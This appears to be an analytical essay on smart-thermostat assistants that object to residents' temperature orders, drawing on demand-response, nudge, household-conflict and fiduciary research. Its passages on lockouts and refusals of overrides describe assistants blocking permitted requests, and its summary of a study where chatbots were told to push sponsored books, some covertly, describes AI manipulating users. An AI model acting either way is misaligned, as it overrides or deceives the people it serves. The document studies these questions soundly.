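If overrides waste 13% of the cut the utility could have had, a lockout would raise the cut to 0.74 ÷ 0.87, or 0.85 kilowatts. The 13% is a reasonable guess, since Sarran and colleagues found the lost share to be about as large as the override rate. The bracket could then fall to 3.86, which happens when 13% of households leave each year, before the total dropped below 3.28. An objection that only halved the number of overrides would raise the cut by less, so fewer households could leave before the total dropped below 3.28.

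| Form of pushback | Cut per home | Most that can leave each year, over five summers | Over ten summers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides allowed without comment | 0.74 kW | 6% (assumed) | 6% (assumed) |
| An objection that halves overrides | 0.80 kW | 10% | 8% |
| A lockout | 0.85 kW | 13% | 9% |

The limits are tighter over ten summers because a household that leaves takes all its later cuts with it.

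The only direct comparison of quitting rates comes from Kier (2016), writing for EnergyHub, a company that sells such programmes. Kier describes a utility pilot in which none of the participants who could override events left, compared with 0.64% of those who could not. Even the higher rate is far below the limits in the table. But the two groups cut demand by the same amount, so the lockout in this pilot brought no extra reduction to offset even those few departures.

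Kier also reports that customers were 20% more likely to sign up when the offer let them override events. This could matter more than how many quit, and a designer who counts only the households that quit will miss it. If 1,000 households join a programme with overrides, about 833 would join one without. In the first summer, before anybody quit, the smaller group would cut 708 kilowatts, at 0.85 kilowatts per household, and the larger group would cut 740. These numbers are weak evidence because the post gives no sample size and doesn't name the utility.

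The result changes if the purpose is to prevent blackouts. If overrides remove 60% of a programme's reliability value, a lockout makes each home two and a half times as valuable. The 833 locked homes would then provide as much reliability as about 2,080 homes that can override, and the lockout would still provide more over five summers even if 40% of households left every year. This is the most favourable case for a lockout, because it uses the largest loss that Wildstein and colleagues report and assumes nobody finds a workaround.

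None of these sums includes the discomfort of people who stay, or the danger to those who stop listening.

### The missing trial

To replace the guesses in that calculation, researchers would have to randomly assign households to assistants that push back to different degrees, then track the households for at least two summers. No such trial seems to exist. The Canadian experiment was long enough, but its app never objected to anything. Xcel's lockout in Colorado affected thousands of homes, but there is no public count of how many households left the program because of it.

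A trial could compare three groups of households: one whose assistant complies silently, one whose assistant complies and mentions the price, and one whose assistant argues once before complying. Each group would need about 1,200 households to distinguish a yearly quitting rate of 6% from one of 9%. The researchers should keep collecting smart-meter data from households that leave, with their permission, so that the results don't describe only those that stayed. They should also log every muted remark and every permanent hold, and ask people who unplug the device why they did.

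Measuring whether people still listen to the assistant's warnings would require a drill. Households would agree at the start that the assistant might test them once or twice a year, at an unpredictable hour, with a harmless warning such as "This is a safety test. Please press the button on the thermostat." If fewer people pressed it in homes where the assistant had remarked on peak prices all summer than in other homes, the remarks would have left those homes less protected against a leaking heater.

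## Whose interests can justify pushback, and how much

An assistant's objections rarely save a household much money, and they may lead residents to stop listening to it. Pushback therefore has to serve an interest worth that risk. Six parties have a stake in the order for 68°F at 4 pm, and the resident is free to disregard the interests of some but not others.

| Whose interest | Strongest pushback it supports | Can the user waive it? |
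|---|---|---|
| The user now | A remark about the price, or a pause to warn of a hidden danger | Yes |
| The user later | A remark, a question before anything irreversible, or a restraint the user chose in advance | Yes, except as they agreed beforehand |
| Other people in the home | A question when comfort is at stake, a refusal when somebody is in danger | Comfort, sometimes; danger, never |
| Neighbours on the grid | A remark on most days, or a refusal in an emergency if the household agreed to one | Yes, except in that emergency |
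| The climate | An efficient default, and a remark for people who want one | Yes |
| The maker or utility | None, beyond protecting the equipment and enforcing terms the user accepted | Yes, outside those terms |

### What households would pay to be nudged

A remark about the price helps the person giving the order only if they are glad to hear it, and few studies of energy feedback have checked whether people are. The economists Hunt Allcott and Judd Kessler checked this for Opower's home energy reports in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (2019).

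*The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, describes how Opower randomly chose about half of 19,929 households in New York State and posted them up to four reports in the winter of 2014–15. The last report came with a survey that offered choices between money and another year of reports. A household might choose between a $10 cheque and a $9 cheque plus four more reports, and taking the $9 meant that it valued the reports at a dollar or more. People could also give up money to stop the reports. Their answers determined what they received, so they had a reason to be honest.

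On average, households would pay about $2.80 for a second year of the reports. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34% did not want them even for free. Reminding people that the reports compared them with their neighbours lowered the average by 69 cents. Heavy users were more likely to say the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

Utilities usually judge such programmes by comparing the running costs with the value of the energy saved. That leaves out what people give up to save it, such as time, comfort and money for insulation. Allcott and Kessler value these sacrifices at about $2.10 per household and put the net gain to society at $0.77. Ignoring the $2.10 would raise the apparent gain to $2.87, almost four times as large. Across all such programmes up to January 2017, the overstatement could come to $620 million. The figures depend on the method, and the 2016 draft of Allcott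 and Kessler's *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* put the gain at $0.49 and the overstatement at sixfold.

The draft also explains why two nudges that save the same energy can affect people's welfare differently. Suppose two residents hear the assistant's remark and both raise the thermostat from 68°F to 74°F. One thought the cheap rate still applied and is glad of the correction. The other knew the price and wanted the cool air, but gave in out of guilt. Both homes save the same energy, but the guilty resident may well be worse off. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about labels for fuel economy and sugary drinks. The average change in what people buy is a poor guide to whether a label helps them, because it also matters whether the label reduces the spread of their mistakes.

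The share of households that would rather not be nudged could be higher than 34% if the remarks are spoken. Allcott and Kessler estimate that using an algorithm to target the reports would double the gain. Inviting people to join would achieve much less, according to the draft, because so few would sign up. An assistant has the easier option of asking the resident, after its first remark about the price, whether they want to hear such remarks in future, and it can stop if they say no.

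### The bill in September

A resident's future self, who will have to pay the electricity bill, has an interest in what the resident does now, but usually a small one. Blonz and colleagues calculated how the price feature in Ontario traded comfort for money in homes that were usually occupied during the day. Residents received between 37 and 57 Canadian cents for each degree Fahrenheit of extra warmth they put up with from 7 am to 7 pm. Someone who refuses that trade on a hot day does their future self little harm.

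Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, suggests judging a potential harm by how severe and likely it is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects anyone else. A slightly higher bill is a mild harm by all these tests. Turning the heating off before a week away in January is more serious, because the pipes may burst and the resident will not be there to notice. The assistant should ask for confirmation before turning it off. If the resident says the water is already off at the main, the assistant should comply.

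### Several people, one thermostat

Most homes have more than one user. For *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) visited 21 Taiwanese families and spoke to 46 parents and children about how they used energy. In one family, the father wanted the air conditioning at about 22°C, which could leave the children freezing. Their mother checked on them before bed and, if they were wrapped tightly in their blankets, raised the temperature to about 26°C.

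Another couple fought over the water heater. The husband capped it at 42°C because he thought it wasteful to heat water further and then mix it with cold. In winter his wife raised it to 50°C, and he turned it back down. Sometimes she found out only after she had undressed. An assistant told to discourage waste would side with the husband, though he knew no better than his wife how warm her shower should be.

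Fathers in the study more often configured the technology, and mothers more often adjusted it when it didn't fit. Ten fathers used automatic schedules for the air conditioning in children's bedrooms. One daughter didn't fall asleep at the same time every night, so her mother had to wait until she was asleep and start the timer by hand. When the mother forgot, her husband messaged her the next morning that the air conditioner was still running.

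Twenty-one families are too few to show how common such arrangements are, but other research has similar findings. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) summarises a study in which the person who ran the smart home was usually a man and gained power over others, who relied on him to change things. Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2020), in *You, Me, and IoT*, interviewed 13 people in shared American homes and surveyed another 508. They found conflicts over monitoring, differences in knowledge and preferences, and the everyday use of devices. They also found that the devices gave some people with special needs more independence.

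The person who sets an energy-saving schedule may not be the one most affected by it. If one adult works in a cooled office while the other is at home with a baby, the office worker can choose the setting and get half the saving while the other adult and the baby spend the day in the heat.

When two adults disagree about comfort, the assistant has no good reason to favour the thriftier one. It could say that somebody else chose 76°F ten minutes ago and ask whether to change it. If the resident says yes, it should apply whatever rule the household has agreed, or follow the latest instruction. This doesn't apply when the instruction would put somebody else in danger.

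### When somebody uses the house against a partner

Some people use household devices to frighten or control those they live with. In *Thermostats, Locks and Lights*, Bowles describes calls to American helplines for victims of domestic abuse. One woman said she had turned on her air conditioner and it switched off without her touching it. Another said the code for her front door changed every day and she couldn't work out why.

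There are no good figures on how often this happens. Brodie, in *Lessons from the Frontline*, reports that referrals to a specialist team at the British charity Refuge rose by 78% between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26. But the team handles economic abuse and all kinds of abuse through technology, and greater awareness could explain some of the rise. Brodie adds that survivors often feel uneasy at home but cannot say how an abuser is misusing the devices.

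A demand response event can look like this kind of abuse, because it changes the temperature when nobody in the house has touched anything. A thermostat should therefore show who made each change, for example "Utility event until 7 pm" or "Changed from Sam's phone at 2:14". eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, finds that many smart devices lack an easily accessible list of who can use them. It also cites research showing that many online portals for controlling these devices did not alert users to login attempts.

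An abuser could also use a record of changes to learn when a partner is at home and what they have touched. Showing recent changes on the wall would be safer than sending them to the account holder's phone. The assistant shouldn't announce that it suspects abuse. It could easily be wrong, and eSafety warns that an abusive person's behaviour may get worse if they learn that somebody is seeking help.

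The assistant has grounds to refuse a remote order that would make an occupied house dangerously hot or cold, whoever holds the account. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) notes that the person who installs a device generally sets the terms of its use. California's limits on remote thermostat settings are an exception, since only the occupant can change them.

### Children and people with dementia

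In the early 1990s, Zimmer cared for his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. When she felt chilly in front of the television, she turned up the thermostat, then turned it up again a few minutes later because she was still cold. Once the room reached about 30°C (86°F), she began turning it down, sometimes as far as 5°C (41°F), where she risked hypothermia. Zimmer locked the thermostat inside a clear plastic box. This stopped the temperature swings, but his mother did not like being locked out.

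Zimmer later proposed a gentler design. The thermostat would look like the old one but treat any turn to the right, however far, as a request for more warmth. It would raise the temperature by only 2°C at a time and stop it from going too high or staying high too long. Unlike the plastic box, this design would let her be warmer whenever she asked.

The design relies on her not noticing the limits, which with most adults would be a reason to reject it. In her case, a carer should know the limits, be able to change them, and check that she really is comfortable. She can't waive the limits herself. This is one carer's experience and a proposal, so it shows what such a thermostat could look like but not how well it would work.

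Children need limits on a few dangerous commands, such as unlocking the front door at night, more than on temperature. One girl in the Taiwanese study noticed within five minutes when her air conditioner switched off at night, and began to cry. An assistant could safely accept her request for cooling, perhaps within a range set by her parents. In another family, the father left a pan drying over a low gas flame and forgot about it. Only his daughter noticed the flame, the next morning. An assistant that ignored everything children said would have ignored any warning from her.

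### Cents on most afternoons, dollars in an emergency

The neighbours and the climate have a stake in the same kilowatt-hours. Blonz and colleagues estimate that the price feature in Ontario cut a home's electricity use by up to 2.18 kilowatt-hours a day, and that the summer of 2019 had 93 weekdays warm enough for it to operate. They value the saving at three possible social costs, meaning the full cost to society of producing one more kilowatt-hour:

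- 2.18 × 93 × C$0.05 = C$10.14
- 2.18 × 93 × C$0.10 = C$20.27
- 2.18 × 93 × C$0.15 = C$30.41

For homes with more efficient air conditioners, the savings over a whole summer range from C$7.58 to C$22.74. A single override in Ontario was associated with about 17 extra minutes of cooling an hour, which uses roughly 0.8 kilowatt-hours and costs society between 4 and 12 cents.

The resident has already paid most of the social cost of that electricity. Peak electricity cost these households about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, so even if the social cost is 15 cents, other people bear only 2 cents. If it is 5 or 10 cents, the resident pays more than the electricity costs society. Customers on a flat rate may pay far less than the true cost at 4 pm, but a better tariff would correct that more fairly than an assistant that argues.

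Harm to the climate is part of the social cost and can be estimated separately. Suppose a gas plant supplies the extra power and emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and each tonne does C$250 of damage. An hour's override then does about 8 cents of damage.

At 12 cents each, a hundred thousand overrides cost society C$12,000 an hour, but refusing them would leave a hundred thousand households hotter than they want to be. The total is a better argument for efficient defaults than for refusing overrides. Blonz and colleagues calculate that if Ontario gave away 100,000 smart thermostats and 24% of them used the feature, demand between 4 and 5 pm would fall by 8 to 11 megawatts, about a quarter of the capacity of a small power plant built for peak hours.

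Prices can also achieve more than persuasion. *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) gathers more than 1,200 estimates from over 600 studies of nudges and prices in five markets. The average electricity nudge cut consumption by 4.75%, about as much as an 11% tax would. But the best energy tax would produce roughly seven times the total benefit of the best nudge. The main calculation assumes that nudges correct people's mistakes, though the ranking stayed the same when List and colleagues relaxed that assumption.

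In a grid emergency, the electricity one home uses may reduce someone else's supply. Suppose people lose C$10 for every kilowatt-hour they go without. An hour's override then costs the neighbours about C$8 if a shortage is certain, but the expected cost is only 8 cents if the extra demand has a 1% chance of causing a power cut. The override may also be unfair, because a household that cools to 68°F relies on others staying at 78°F to keep the power on.

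This is enough to justify a refusal if the household has agreed to one and a grid coordinator has declared the emergency. It is less clear that it justifies refusing a household that never agreed. Mill's harm principle gives that power to society, not to a thermostat maker, which has little idea how close the grid is to failing. A maker shouldn't use a software update to impose a rule on every home, though a legislature could impose one after a public debate.

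The parent upstairs could have much more at stake than the neighbours do.

| Situation | Assumption | Value of one hour's extra cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to society on an ordinary afternoon | 0.8 kWh at 5 to 15 cents | C$0.04 to C$0.12 |
| Cost to neighbours in an emergency | They are certain to lose the same 0.8 kWh, at C$10 each | C$8 |
| Benefit to a frail person in a dangerously hot room | Cooling lowers the chance of death by 1 in 100,000, and preventing a death is worth C$8 million | C$80 |

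The numbers for the emergency and the frail person's risk are invented, so only their rough sizes matter. With these numbers, the benefit of the cooling would outweigh the harm to the neighbours even if it lowered the parent's risk of death by only one in a million. That holds only if the parent is in danger from the heat and not from the cold air. A blackout would also leave other frail people without cooling, so the exemption should cover only people at risk, not everyone who finds 78°F unpleasant.

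### Whose saving it is

Suppose the assistant says during the emergency, "Staying at 78 will save you money." This is true, but the resident would save about 10 cents an hour, while the neighbours or the utility would save C$8. The company has presented its own saving as a benefit to the resident by mentioning only the resident's small share.

Claims about public benefit need the same care. Everyday Electric, a thermostat company called Renew Home until October 2026, runs a network of household devices. In *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant*, Martucci (2026) reports the chief executive's view that this network can reduce the need for new power plants and hold down costs for all ratepayers. That may well be right, but the benefit is spread across everyone on the grid, while a few households give up the cooling and the company gains a customer.

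Erickson argues that conversational assistants should be fiduciaries, like doctors and lawyers, who must act in their clients' interests. An assistant whose maker stands to gain from its advice should disclose the conflict, remove it or decline to advise. Erickson would require disclosure if a reasonable person would think the assistant was compromised by its ownership or financial interests. A thermostat that recommends 74°F while its maker earns money from the utility would clearly meet that test.

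*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) is stricter and treats a conflict of interest as a breach of loyalty whether or not it does any harm. By that standard, the maker would be in breach even if 74°F happened to suit the resident.

One worry about fiduciary assistants is that they might resist users more, for the users' own good. Erickson gives the example of a user who asks which vape is best, and concludes that the assistant may warn about the risks but should act as an adviser, not a moral authority. A duty of loyalty limits whose interests can shape the assistant's objections, but doesn't permit it to refuse the resident cool air.

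Disclosure alone may do little to protect people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
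|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and the labels helped people notice the promotion but made no statistically significant difference to what they chose. A resident may be harder to persuade than a reader, because a warm room bothers people sooner than a mediocre e-book does. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who preferred to keep their book over a $1 bonus fell by about five percentage points in each group that a chatbot had tried to persuade.

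Users may be able to protect themselves better than labels can. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short extra request from the user stopped all twelve models tested from favoring sponsored recommendations, though it did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. A resident could ask for a side-by-side comparison of the hourly cost of keeping the home at 68°F, 72°F and 76°F, which would leave less room for slanted advice.

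Disclosure is still worth having, because residents need to know whose interest is behind an objection before they can decide whether to waive it. They can dismiss a request from the utility on an ordinary afternoon, but not a warning that the parent's bedroom has reached 88°F. The assistant might say:

> I've set it to 68. Your utility asked homes to stay at 78 until seven, and it pays our company for each home that does. Going back to 78 would save you about 10 cents an hour.

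If a maker would be embarrassed to have its assistant say this, it should change the contract with the utility.

### Evidence that would settle the disputes

Researchers could repeat Allcott and Kessler's survey with a talking assistant. After a month of remarks about the price, they would offer each household a choice between another summer of remarks and $9, or a summer without them and $10, then vary the amounts in both directions. If most people would pay to stop the remarks, the assistant should say nothing about money unless asked.

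To find out whose interests the advice serves, a maker could install the same assistant in two randomly chosen groups of homes and give only one group's assistants the utility's instructions. On afternoons with the same prices and temperatures, any difference in recommendations between the groups would measure the utility's influence. An outside auditor should run the comparison, since the maker has an incentive not to look closely.

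The danger to the parent is the most important unknown. With residents' consent, researchers could record bedroom temperatures in several thousand homes and link them to hospital records. They would need to estimate how the risk changes with temperature, length of exposure and age, and whether strong cooling ever causes harm. For emergencies, utilities could publish how much spare capacity remained at the worst moment and how many homes they would have had to cut off without the thermostats.

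Surveys of thermostat programmes should include everyone who lives in the house, because a programme that satisfies 90% of account holders could still be making their partners miserable. Researchers should ask each person in private whether they were comfortable and whether they felt able to change the temperature.

To guard against abuse, eSafety recommends "abusability testing", in which testers look for ways to misuse a product, and says people who have experienced abuse should help design the safeguards. Before a thermostat goes on sale, one tester could control the account from a phone while another stays in the house with only the wall control. If the tester with the phone can make the house unbearably cold without the other finding out who did it, the thermostat isn't ready to sell.
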